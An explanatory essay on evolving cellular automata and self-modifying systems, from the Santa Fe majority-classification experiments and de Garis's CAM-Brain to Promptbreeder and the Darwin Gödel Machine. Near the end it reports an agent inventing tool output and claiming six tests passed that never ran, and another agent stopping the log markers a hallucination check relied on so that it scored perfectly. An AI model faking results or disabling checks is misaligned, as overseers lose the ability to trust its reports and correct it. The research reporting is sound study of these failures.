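Melanie Mitchell, James Crutchfield and Rajarshi Das, working together at the Santa Fe Institute in the 1990s, wanted to know whether evolution could make such structures do useful work. Their task starts with a ring of 149 cells, each set to 1 or 0. Within about 300 steps, every cell should hold whichever value was in the majority at the start. (The number of cells is odd so that there are no ties.) An ordinary computer could do this easily by counting the ones, but no cell in the automaton can count them all, because each responds only to itself and the three cells on either side.

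The obvious rule, in which each cell adopts the majority state of the seven cells in its neighborhood, fails completely. Patches of ones and patches of zeros form within a few steps, and they stay forever because the rule has no way to determine which patch should replace the other where they meet.

Seven cells can take 2^7 patterns, so a rule is a string of 128 bits, one output for each pattern. There are 2^128 such strings, about 3 × 10^38. *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das, 1996) describes a search through them that began with 100 random rules. In each generation, the program ran every rule on 100 new starting rings, and the rule's fitness was the share it classified correctly. A ring counted as correct only if all 149 cells were right at the end. The program kept the 20 best rules unchanged and filled the other 80 places with offspring.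 It made each one by joining the front part of one survivor's string to the back part of another's and then flipping two bits. Each run lasted 100 generations, and the researchers did 300 runs.

The runs produced three kinds of rule. In 11 runs, the best rule turned almost every ring to the same colour, which is right half the time. In 280, the rule turned the ring to one colour unless the ring contained a solid block of the other, typically seven or eight cells long. Such a block grew until it filled the ring. This works fairly well because long blocks of a colour are more common when that colour is in the majority. The remaining 9 runs produced more sophisticated rules.

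The figures below give the share of correct answers on 10,000 rings whose cells were set by coin flips. These are the hardest cases because the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly always close. About two thirds of such 149-cell rings have between 69 and 80 ones.

| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local majority, written by hand | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always the same answer, evolved | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
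| Block expansion, evolved | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Best "particle" rule, evolved | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |

During evolution, the block-expanding rules had scored about 90%. The training rings covered all mixtures evenly, from nearly all zeros to nearly all ones, and most of those are easy to classify. A larger ring also contains more long blocks by chance, whichever state has the majority, so expanding blocks stops working as the ring grows. The fitness score could not have shown that the search had found a rule suited to 149-cell rings and easy mixtures.

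### How the best rules work

In the best rules, the boundaries between regions carry information along the ring. The researchers call these boundaries particles. Each local patch first becomes all ones or all zeros, as under the majority rule. Where ones on the left meet zeros on the right, the boundary stays in place. Where zeros on the left meet ones on the right, a strip of alternating ones and zeros forms and widens by one cell per step in each direction. This compares the sizes of the two regions, because the strip uses up the smaller one first.

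Suppose the ring has settled into one region of 69 zeros and one of 80 ones. After 69 steps the strip has replaced all the zeros and reached the stationary boundary. The collision produces a new boundary between the ones and the strip. According to the catalogue of speeds from Mitchell and colleagues, this boundary moves at three cells per step, while the far edge of the strip moves ahead of it at one. The strip is 138 cells wide by then and shrinks by two cells per step, so after another 69 steps it has vanished and every cell is 1. A ring with two regions therefore becomes uniform after twice as many steps as the smaller region has cells. A real starting ring has many regions, and the same process repeats at larger and larger scales until one colour remains.

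Evolution reached this design indirectly. In the run that Mitchell and colleagues followed closely, the first useful rule turned everything to ones and scored 0.5. The alternating strip appeared by generation 8, but it was useless then, because the researchers could remove it from the rule without changing the fitness. Over the next ten generations, mutations altered the speeds of the boundaries until the strip did its present job. At generation 16, the boundary that should stand still was drifting by half a cell per step, so the larger region sometimes lost, but by generation 18 the drift had stopped.

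None of this is visible in the 128 bits of the rule table. Sipper compares the table to the weights of a trained neural network, which also can't be understood by looking at them. Crutchfield and James Hanson had developed a method that analyses behaviour instead. It identifies the regions with a simple repeating pattern and erases them from the record of a run, leaving only the boundaries and their collisions. Crutchfield and colleagues used these boundaries and collisions to explain why one evolved rule beat another and which mistakes it would make. They reached this understanding only after the rules had evolved, and it took a separate research programme.

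In Sipper's account, the evolved rules never scored above 0.95 on the fitness test, while a rule that Péter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin had published in 1978 for another purpose scored about 0.98. The best rules known to Crutchfield and colleagues classified about 85% of the hard 149-cell rings. In 1995 Mark Land and Richard Belew proved that no two-state rule can classify every ring of every size correctly. The automaton's only record of its starting state is the present state of its cells, so a perfect rule could never let the majority switch from one state to the other, even for one step. Land and Belew showed that any rule with a fixed reach must break this condition on some ring, because a single cell beyond that reach can decide the majority.

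### The billion-neuron brain

While the Santa Fe group was evolving strings of 128 bits, Hugo de Garis was planning to evolve an artificial brain at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto. He had already simulated a four-legged creature called LIZZY, evolving a separate small neural network for each behavior, such as walking straight, turning, pecking at food and mating. Nearly every network he tried to evolve had worked, but each one he added slowed the simulation on his Macintosh, so he concluded that he needed special hardware.

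De Garis, in *"CAM-Brain": ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996), described a plan to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001, perhaps to control a robot kitten with a thousand behaviours. The neurons would grow inside a cellular automaton.

1. A short trail, three cells wide, lies in an otherwise empty grid.
2. A sequence of growth signals travels down the middle of the trail. One entry in the rule table, for example, turns a cell from state 1 to state 5 when the cell behind it is in state 5 and its other neighbours are in state 2. This moves signal 5 forward by one cell.
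3. When a signal reaches the end of the trail, the trail extends, turns or forks, depending on the signal.
4. Where two trails collide, they may form a synapse, a junction between neurons.
5. When growth stops, the same trails carry neural signals, and the program scores the network's output.

Evolution changed only the sequence of growth signals, so this was a developmental encoding. De Garis wrote the automaton's rules himself. Because trails can collide in so many ways, the two-dimensional version needed 11,000 rules, and the three-dimensional one was expected to need 150,000. The two-dimensional version evolved networks that gave a constant output, oscillated at a chosen frequency, or detected how a line moved across 16 sensors. Evolving the oscillator took a full day on a workstation.

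He based his forecast for 2001 on the time needed to grow and test a network of four neurons, which was 6.6 minutes on the workstation. At that rate, testing 10 networks in each of 100 generations took 4.6 days. He estimated that a hundred machines with the electronics of 2001 could evolve a billion neurons in two months, but he used the same thousand tests for a billion neurons as for four. The time for one test may well grow in proportion to the number of neurons, but there is no reason why the number of tests should stay the same. Even in the ten-bit problem, that number rises with the length of the string.

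### What the project delivered

The project later switched to a simpler automaton called CoDi, in which cells pass one-bit signals. *CoDi Technique* (Buller, Chodakowski and colleagues, 1999) describes its basic module, a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells with room for up to 1,152 neurons and a genotype of about 91,000 bits. Michael Korkin's company Genobyte built the hardware, the CAM-Brain Machine, from 72 reprogrammable chips that updated up to 131 billion cells per second. The machine could hold 64,640 modules, or about 75 million neurons, which is 7.5% of the original target. *An artificial brain* (De Garis and Korkin, 2001) still describes a plan to use the modules for the kitten.

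These figures describe capacity, but the modules that Buller and colleagues reported evolving in a software simulator were modest. One turned the frequency of incoming pulses into a delay and scored 0.974 on the examples it had evolved on. Another, a memory unit, switched on after four pulses in a row on one input and off after four in a row on another. It scored a perfect 1.0 on 32 new examples. Buller and colleagues anticipated the objection that ordinary neural networks could already read handwriting, while CoDi could only delay a signal or store one bit. They answered that the Wright brothers' aeroplane had also compared badly with a train, but the lack of larger successes since then weakens the comparison.

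Damien Broderick (2002), in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, reposted de Garis's own account of how the project ended. The account is one side of a bitter quarrel, but nothing in it suggests that anyone had assembled a working brain. In 2000 de Garis moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which bought one of the four machines for half a million dollars. The old building had poor air-conditioning, and the power often failed when someone turned the machine on. It worked after a move to a larger building, but by then the head of the laboratory had stopped paying for it, and the hardware designer switched it off over the internet. De Garis had seen it run for about a month, and he wrote that it evolved modules in a few seconds. Starlab went bankrupt in the middle of 2001. By the summer of 2002 his group was working on quantum algorithms, which he expected to make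 evolutionary ones mostly redundant.

### Would evolved brains be beyond their makers?

De Garis, who hoped to build artificial brains, argued in his 1996 paper that evolution has "complexity independence". As long as the fitness score keeps rising, it doesn't matter how complicated the system becomes inside, so engineers can build things too complex for them to design or understand. He conceded that the products would tend to be black boxes, and that this might not be good science. In a later passage, reproduced in a forum post titled *Are you a Cosmist or a Terran?*, he dismissed Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the fictional rules that stop robots from harming people, as naive. He argued that an artificial brain would contain so many interacting circuits that nobody could predict its behaviour, and its builders would always risk being surprised.

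The engineering half of the claim holds only "as long as the fitness score keeps rising". In the Santa Fe experiments the score usually stopped rising too soon, and 291 of 300 runs ended with a rule that was no better than guessing on large rings. The complexity of the solution mattered there because the good rules needed several features to fit together, and most runs stopped at a simpler rule that scored almost as well.

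His prediction about understanding was never properly tested, because the project never produced a brain. The design was also less opaque than the prediction suggests. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, describe a system in which people specify the function of each module and the connections between modules, and evolution fills in the modules themselves.

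The memory unit that evolved to respond to four pulses unexpectedly also responded to three, and worked almost properly with two. Buller and colleagues found this by testing, and it did no harm. But in a brain of 64,640 connected modules, thousands of such unplanned responses could combine, and people who had tested each module alone would not have seen the combinations. This is the best argument for de Garis's view, though it would apply equally to a large system of hand-written parts whose quirks nobody had recorded. The machine stopped when its supplier switched it off from another continent, but this is evidence only about controlling machines that store one bit.

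### Encodings that grow a network

CAM-Brain needed thousands of hand-written rules before evolution could start, but later developmental and other indirect encodings need far fewer. Frédéric Gruau had already shown with cellular encoding that a short program of cell divisions can grow a family of networks. Two more recent methods extend this idea in different ways.

Kenneth Stanley, David D'Ambrosio and Jason Gauci introduced HyperNEAT in *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks* (2009). HyperNEAT places the neurons of the target network at points in space. A second, smaller network takes the coordinates of any two neurons and returns the weight of the connection between them. Evolution changes only the smaller network. If the weight depends only on the distance between the two neurons, for example, the same local wiring appears everywhere. If the smaller network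 treats left and right the same, the wiring is symmetrical.

The same description can produce networks of different sizes. Stanley and colleagues evolved a description of a network that finds the larger of two squares in an image of 11 × 11 points, then used it to wire a network for 55 × 55 points without further evolution. The number of possible connections between input and output rose from about 15,000 to about 9 million. Clune, Stanley and colleagues (2011), in *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity*, found that the advantage of this indirect encoding over a direct one shrinks as the problem becomes less regular. A description that applies one pattern everywhere handles exceptions poorly, and much of what an intelligent system knows consists of exceptions, which it would have to learn after growth.

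Neural developmental programs bring back the growth that HyperNEAT leaves out. Every neuron in the growing network runs a copy of the same small neural network. In each round, connected neurons exchange signals, and the small network then determines whether each neuron divides. Another shared network sets the strength of each connection from the states of the two neurons it joins. The 2023 work on self-assembling networks used this method to grow working controllers for standard small problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Researchers have solved these problems for decades without growing networks, so the result does not yet show that growth is needed.

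### Neural cellular automata

The Santa Fe rules were tables, which can't be trained by gradient descent. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Alexander Mordvintsev, Ettore Randazzo and colleagues replaced the table with a small neural network. Each cell of a two-dimensional grid holds 16 numbers. Four give its colour and transparency, and the other twelve have no assigned meaning and serve as signals between cells. At each step, the network takes a cell's numbers and a measure of how they change across the neighbouring cells, and outputs an adjustment to the cell's numbers. Only a random half of the cells update at a time, so the system doesn't depend on a common clock.

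Training starts from a single live cell. The automaton runs for 64 to 96 steps, and the program compares the result with a target picture, such as a cartoon lizard. Gradient training, not evolution, then adjusts the network's roughly 8,000 weights. The method is still fully a developmental program, because the automaton produces the picture only by growing it.

The first automata drew the lizard correctly, but when they ran past the trained number of steps, many of the lizards decayed or grew into shapeless masses. The researchers then started some training runs from the results of earlier ones, and the automata learned to maintain the pattern. Finally, they erased parts of the pattern during training, and the automata learned to regrow large missing pieces of the lizard, although no cell held a copy of the whole.

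The lizard is 40 cells wide and 40 high, with four numbers for each cell, or 6,400 numbers in total. The rule that grows it has more weights than that, so it lacks the compression that makes the human genome such an attractive model. In this case, growth adds the ability to repair damage. Mordvintsev and colleagues obtained that ability by training for it, which suggests that a developer who wants some other property in a grown system, such as stopping at a certain size, should also expect to have to train and test for it.

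### How far have grown systems got?

Researchers have recently tested such automata on puzzles associated with general intelligence. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, and must work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. In *CAX: Cellular Automata Accelerated in JAX* (2025), Maxence Faldor and Antoine Cully tested an automaton on a one-dimensional version of ARC. The automaton solved about 60% of the tasks, compared with about 42% for GPT-4.

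*ARC-NCA* (Guichard, Reimers and colleagues, 2025) tested cellular automata on the full two-dimensional puzzles and reported results roughly level with those of the language model GPT-4.5, at a fraction of the cost. GPT-4.5 is a weak baseline, since it solved only about one in ten of ARC's held-out puzzles, while an early version of OpenAI's o3 had already solved about three in four in December 2024. The method is also far from general, because it trains a new automaton for every puzzle and carries nothing it learns from one to the next.

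Other researchers search for interesting automata instead of training them for a task. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, scored simulations using a model trained to match pictures with captions. The model can measure how well a simulation matches a phrase, or how long the simulation keeps producing pictures unlike its earlier ones. They applied the second measure to the 262,144 rules of the same general type as the Game of Life, the best-known two-dimensional automaton, and found some that keep changing as the Game of Life does. The model scores only how the pictures look, so a pattern can score well without being able to do anything.

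*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) uses automata more indirectly. It reports that a language model learns ordinary text faster, and ends up predicting it up to 6% better, if it first trains on sequences produced by random neural automata. The automata supply only the preliminary training data, and any intelligence develops in a conventional network trained by gradient descent. This may be the most useful role anyone has found for them so far. No system grown from local rules has come near the range of a current language model, and none of these experiments provides a measured trend for forecasting when one might.

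### Why a known rule need not reveal its future

If someone grew an intelligence in a cellular automaton, there is a mathematical argument that its builders might not know what the system would do, even though they would know its rule exactly.

Some cellular automata are universal, meaning that they can carry out any computation a computer can, given the right starting pattern. John Conway showed this for the Game of Life, which he invented, and Matthew Cook published a proof for Rule 110 in 2004. In both proofs, travelling structures serve as signals, and their collisions perform the logic. Crutchfield and colleagues point out that these constructions are demonstrations in principle, and that it is very hard to find the starting pattern for a computation one wants.

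No method can predict, for every starting pattern of a universal automaton, whether a certain signal will ever appear. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable. The proof rests on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. For any program, one can construct a starting pattern in which the signal appears if and only if the program stops. A method that could always predict the signal could therefore also determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

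The theorem requires an unlimited grid. A finite ring has a finite number of configurations, so it must eventually repeat itself, and everything it will ever do can in principle be computed. But a ring of 149 cells has about 7 × 10^44 configurations, and a computer running a billion steps per second could need more than 10^28 years to go through them. For some rules, there is also little hope of a general shortcut that avoids simulating the system. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting Rule 110 is as hard as any problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps. If a widely held conjecture is true, even an enormous number of processors working in parallel could not make the prediction dramatically faster than running the automaton.

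### What undecidability leaves open

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every starting pattern, but it doesn't make any particular automaton unpredictable. Rule 90, for example, produces intricate-looking patterns that are easy to predict. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Over two steps, the contributions of the middle cell cancel, so the result depends only on the two cells at distance two. The same cancellation happens over four steps, eight steps and every higher power of two, so the state of a cell after 1,048,576 steps depends on just two cells of the starting row.

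Even the majority problem has an exact solution if the designer can switch rules partway through. Fukś (1997), in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules*, uses two of the 256 simplest rules in turn. The first, Rule 184, behaves like traffic in one lane, with each 1 moving a cell to the right if that cell holds a 0. After a number of steps equal to about half the length of the ring, the ones and zeros alternate, except for blocks of two or more adjacent cells in the majority state. The second rule sets each cell to the majority value among itself and its two neighbours, which spreads those blocks until they fill the ring. This provably gives the right answer for every ring that has a majority. It doesn't contradict Land and Belew, because an outside clock has to tell all the cells when to change rules. Their theorem is also a firm prediction about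 automata, and it covers every two-state rule.

Evolved rules can be tested even when nobody has proved that they work. Crutchfield and colleagues measured the accuracy of theirs to within about half a percentage point. But such a measurement applies only to rings like those tested. One block-expanding rule was fairly accurate on rings of 149 cells but did no better than chance on rings of 999. This problem would be severe for a grown intelligence, because its builders could test it in only a tiny share of the situations it might meet.

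Undecidability also applies to ordinary software. Every general-purpose programming language is universal, so no tool can verify every program written in it. Programmers still regularly prove useful things about particular programs because they choose a structure that makes the proof possible, much as Fukś chose two rules whose behaviour he could calculate. An evolutionary search, by contrast, keeps whatever scores well, and it won't favour designs that people can analyse unless someone sets up the encoding or the fitness function to favour them.

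## What happens when the way mutations are made also evolves?

The designer of an evolutionary search normally writes the mutation operator and never changes it. In the ten-bit problem, for example, each bit flips with probability 1/10 in every round. But an operator is a number or a piece of code, so a programmer can store it in the genotype, where it will mutate and pass to offspring. This could speed up the search, because the most useful mutation size varies during the search. It also means the designer no longer decides how far an offspring may differ from its parent.

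### A step size that offspring inherit

The simplest version comes from evolution strategies, whose history and design principles Beyer and Schwefel (2002) set out in *Evolution strategies*. Each genotype holds a solution x, which is a list of numbers, and a step size σ. To make an offspring, the program changes the step size and then uses the new step size to change the solution:

σ' = σ · exp(τ · N(0,1))

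x' = x + σ' · N(0, I)

N(0,1) is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and N(0, I) is one such draw for each number in x. The programmer chooses τ, which determines how fast the step size can change. If τ is 0.3, a draw of +1 multiplies σ by 1.35 and a draw of −1 multiplies it by 0.74. The exponential keeps σ positive and makes doubling as likely as halving. The order of the two lines matters because the program uses σ' to make x', so the new solution's score also tests the new step size.

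The fitness function measures only x, but selection also acts on σ, because some step sizes produce better solutions than others. Suppose x is a single number and the target is zero. Half the offspring have a step size of 0.5 and half have a step size of 2. The table shows what happens when the parents are far from the target and when they are close.

| Parents at | To survive, offspring must land | Chance with step 0.5 | Chance with step 2 | Share of survivors with the larger step |
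|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | closer than 9 to zero | 2.3% | 30.9% | 93% |
| 0.5 | closer than 0.1 to zero | 9.7% | 3.9% | 29% |

When step size is heritable, large mutation steps spread while the population is far from an optimum, and small ones spread as it gets close. Rechenberg's older method instead adjusted the step size with a hand-written rule in the algorithm's central loop. The rule lengthened the step when more than one offspring in five succeeded and shortened it when fewer did.

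### Why selection can settle on too little mutation

In this example, a good step size helps in the same round. On harder problems, the benefit may come much later. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) tested this case in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*. They used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves and compete for space. Programs that could perform certain logical functions ran faster and so reproduced faster. Each population had 3,600 programs of 100 instructions and evolved for about 15,000 generations.

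Clune and colleagues first tried 15 fixed mutation rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per program per generation. The best was about 4.6. They then let the rate itself mutate, by a rule much like the one for σ, starting from either 10 or 0.001. In both cases the rate ended far below the best value, and the populations that started at 10 passed through the best rate on the way down. Their final fitness was almost ten orders of magnitude lower than at the best fixed rate.

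Clune and colleagues showed why by making programs that mutated at the best rate compete with otherwise identical programs that never mutated. In all 50 runs, the programs without mutation drove the others extinct in fewer than 40 generations, even though they could never improve again.

The ten-bit problem shows the same conflict on a small scale. With one zero left, 43% of offspring are at least as good as their parent at a flip rate of 1/10, compared with 91% at a rate of 1/100. The lineage with the lower rate needs about 109 trials on average to solve the problem, while the other needs 26. Until then, the lower-rate lineage leaves twice as many undamaged offspring, so it can take over the population before the improvement arrives.

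How close an evolving mutation rate comes to the best value depends on how long a population must wait for an improvement. In a second set of experiments, Clune and colleagues used simple problems where they could place a "valley" of low fitness between a poor solution and a good one. With no valley or a narrow one, the mutation rate evolved to nearly the best value. With wide valleys, it fell to a small fraction of that value. The fall reinforced itself, because a lower rate makes a leap across the valley less likely, which prolongs the wait and gives still lower rates time to spread. Programmers had already noticed that self-adjusting mutation rates did well on toy problems but disappointed on complex ones. Clune and colleagues think valleys are the reason, and that a high fixed rate will often work better.

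Selection can also raise mutation rates. University of New Mexico's *Mutation Rate Evolution* argues that short-sighted selection favours higher rates. A lineage that mutates often gains at once when it hits on a beneficial change, and its high rate spreads along with the change, whereas a lineage that mutates less benefits only slowly from carrying less damage. Clune and colleagues reply that such a runaway increase seems to need a fitness landscape without wide valleys. The environment also matters. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes a simulation of protein evolution by Earl and Deem in which selection favoured larger genetic changes when conditions shifted faster or further. So a designer who makes the mutation rate heritable can't predict whether it will rise or fall unless she knows a good deal about the problem.

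### Can a lineage get better at evolving?

Evolvability is the capacity of a lineage to produce offspring with useful heritable changes. The mutation rate affects it, and so does the way a body grows, as with the robot whose four legs share a single rule.

Researchers disagree about whether selection can favour evolvability itself. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, describe evolution as self-referential, because its products change how variation, selection and inheritance work from then on. They explain the conventional view that selection can't favour evolvability, because it acts on how well organisms do now and so can't favour a way of growing for its usefulness in an environment the lineage has never met. On this view, without selection among whole lineages over long periods, changes to development seem as likely to hinder later adaptation as to help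 it.

Watson and colleagues think that learning theory can explain how evolvability increases without foresight. A neural network adjusts only to past examples, but it often handles new ones well if they share some structure with the old. In the same way, development that evolved over many past environments could produce useful variation in a new one, but only to the extent that the new environment resembles the past ones.

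Experiments with artificial systems have not settled whether adaptive mutation rates help or harm evolvability. In *Biomaker CA*, Randazzo and Mordvintsev (2023) note that researchers have found evidence of both. They guess that some forms of adaptive mutation are necessary and that others trap a population in a poor state. They built a simulated ecosystem where plants grow by cellular automaton rules, and researchers can supply any mutation operator and watch how the lineages fare.

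### What mutates the mutator?

A step size is a single number, and the formula that changes it stays fixed. If the whole mutation procedure can evolve, something has to change it, and something else may have to change whatever does that. Researchers have stopped this regress in several ways.

In a 1987 thesis, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed applying genetic programming to itself, so that programs on one level modify the programs below them and get credit for the improvements that result. In principle there can be any number of levels, but an actual run has to start with a procedure that a person wrote.

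In *Meta-Genetic Programming* (1998), Bruce Edmonds evolved two populations. One holds candidate solutions, and the other holds operators, which are also program trees and specify how to cut up parents and join the pieces. An operator does well if the offspring it produces improve on their parents. In the basic arrangement, ordinary fixed operators vary the evolving ones, so no further level of evolving operators is needed. Edmonds also considered letting the population of operators act on itself. He tested the method on the parity problem, which asks whether the number of active inputs is odd. He warned that the language for writing operators must preserve variation in the population of solutions.

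In Lee Spector's "autoconstructive evolution", introduced in 2001, each individual is a program that works on the problem and also builds its own offspring. The code that makes the changes is therefore part of what it changes, and there is no separate level for operators. The surrounding system still runs the programs, scores them and decides which offspring are acceptable. It needs rules against exact copying, because a program that clones itself perfectly leaves many undamaged offspring and stops evolution, much like the programs in Avida that never mutated. Spector and colleagues write in *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (2016) that the approach had not solved hard problems until then. Their new version solved a benchmark programming task, partly because it had stricter rules for how offspring must differ from their parents.

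Schmidhuber's later Gödel machine, from 2003, is a single program that may rewrite any part of its own software. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains that this includes the part that searches for proofs, but that the machine may make a change only after proving that the change is beneficial. This proof requirement ends the regress. The design is theoretical because hardly anyone can prove that a change to a complicated program will help.

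Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied evolving operators to language models in *Promptbreeder* (2023). Each member of the population combines prompts for a task with a mutation prompt, an instruction for changing them. The system compares two members on a batch of questions and overwrites the loser with an altered copy of the winner. A language model makes the alteration by following the mutation prompt. Sometimes the model also rewrites the mutation prompt, following a fixed instruction to summarise and improve it. The model itself does not change either. On arithmetic and common-sense tests, the evolved prompts did better than the hand-written prompting methods of the time, such as telling the model to think step by step.

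### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Promptbreeder could change only text, but *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) let a system rewrite its own program. It kept the Gödel machine's aim of a program that improves itself, but tested changes instead of requiring proof that they help. Each individual is a coding agent, a Python program that gives a language model tools and a procedure for working on software. Evolution starts from one simple agent with two tools, one that runs commands and one that displays or overwrites whole files. Each round has five steps.

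1. The outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The outer program tests the child on coding tasks.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

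So the agent is both the solution and a large part of the mutation operator. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at changing its own program, since both are programming tasks. If so, selecting for higher scores also improves the mutation operator in the same round, and this largely removes the long delay that misled selection in Avida.

The choice of parent guards against the short-sightedness that remains. Each agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight:

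weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. An agent that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the program is almost three times as likely to choose it. An agent that solves only 20% and has no children still gets 0.05, so even weak agents have a chance to start a line of improvements.

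### Does changing the modifier help?

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent must fix real problems from Python projects so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot has programming exercises in several languages. The researchers also ran three reduced versions of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
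| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Most of the improvement came without changing the agent that made the modifications. When the starting agent made every modification, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, and letting agents modify themselves added another 11. Keeping an archive of earlier agents to build on mattered more. When each agent built only on the latest one, a single bad modification held back every later agent, and the score hardly rose. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored below their own parents.

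The Polyglot column covers only 50 tasks, so the ten-point gap between the full system and the version with a fixed modifier is five tasks. Picking the best of many agents on so few tasks also favours agents that scored well by luck. On the full benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, while the starting agent stayed at 14.2%. The gain is still large, and it can't come from answers the language model had memorised, because the first and last agents used the same model.

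There is more direct evidence that the agents became better at modifying themselves. In the full system, 51.3% of offspring could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change. But the share was also 32.5% when agents modified themselves and the system always built on the latest one. Self-modification improved the mutation operator only when the system could draw good parents from the archive.

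A human engineer might have written the same changes. Agents became able to view selected lines of a file and to replace one piece of text instead of the whole file. Later agents made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best. These changes carried over unevenly to other models. The best SWE-bench agent, which evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 59.5% with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. The best Polyglot agent, which evolved with o3-mini, beat the starting agent by little more than one point with the two Claude models.

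A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, about twice as much as the reduced versions. The resulting agent performed about as well as the best open agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked, but worse than the best closed ones. Zhang and colleagues did not need to understand in advance which changes would help, but they had to run a great many tests to find out.

### An agent that disabled the check

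As a precaution, Zhang and colleagues ran all agents inside sandboxes, isolated environments with time limits and little network access. The agents could change only their own Python code, and the archive recorded every modification so that people could review it. The researchers never used the evolved agents on real software projects. They published the code with a warning that model-written programs may behave destructively, though they consider openly malicious behaviour highly unlikely.

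The prompt for o1 included the hidden tests for the task that the parent had failed, so a proposal could have told the agent to hard-code the answers. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this in the logs, and the successful transfers to other benchmarks are also evidence against it.

Cheating did occur in a separate experiment. When the language model's input grew very long, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one log it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none of them. Sakana AI's own account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, adds that the invented log then became part of the agent's context, so the agent went on as if its changes had passed.

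Zhang and colleagues asked the system to evolve a remedy for invented tool calls. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code wrote markers into the log. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call, and the agent lost points. In a run of 150 rounds, agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2.0 with a real improvement that removed some of the invented tool calls from the output. Agent 114 scored 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it had not solved the problem. It had stopped writing the markers, although its instructions forbade changing them, so the check had nothing to detect.

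The researchers noticed this because they could read the modification in the archive. The change looks like routine tidying, and a comment in the new code describes it as a switch to a structured format. Whether it was a deliberate evasion or an accident, selection would have favoured it. The agents could not see or edit the function that computed the score. Such cheating happened more often when the researchers left the function visible. But the function relied on records produced by the agents' own code, which the agents could edit, so the check was only partly outside the self-modifying system.

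### What later systems can change

Researchers have since extended the design in two ways. The first is to improve the search around the agents while leaving their powers much the same. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, judges a potential parent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, so an agent with a mediocre score can rank highly if its descendants do well. This is a deliberate form of the selection among lineages that Watson and colleagues found missing in nature, since it rewards the ability to produce good offspring. But human researchers wrote the measure, and the agents can't edit it.

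*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each modification on a comparison of how several agents handled the same task, so that it can trace a success to a particular difference in their code. Earlier systems usually based a change on one agent's failure at one task. The comparison makes the mutations better informed, as Turing wanted them to be.

Other systems let agents modify more of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Gödel Agent, which alters its own program while it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which develops new tools for itself during a task. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not edit the step in which o1 diagnosed failures. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and a 2026 system called Hyperagents make the modification procedure itself editable, with reported gains in more than one domain.

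According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Dream-RSI revises its rules for what to try next. It tests new rules on records of past searches and leaves the coding agent unchanged. The Red Queen Gödel Machine goes further by evolving the evaluators together with the agents they evaluate. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes the work as preliminary and says longer runs are needed to find out how far it can scale.

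### When a limit on change becomes a trait

With a fixed mutation operator, the designer can set a limit that applies to every offspring the search produces. If the step size is fixed at 1, for example, about one offspring in 1.7 million lands more than 5 away from its parent. If the step size is heritable, with τ at 0.3 as before, six draws of +1 in one line of descent raise it from 1 to about 6. At that step size, 41% of offspring land more than 5 away from their parents.

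The program has followed the designer's formula throughout, but the limit on the size of change has become a trait of each lineage. It will last only if the lineages that keep it do at least as well as those that lose it. Heritable mutation adds this control problem to ordinary evolutionary search because it makes the designer's limits on the size and kind of change subject to selection for something else.

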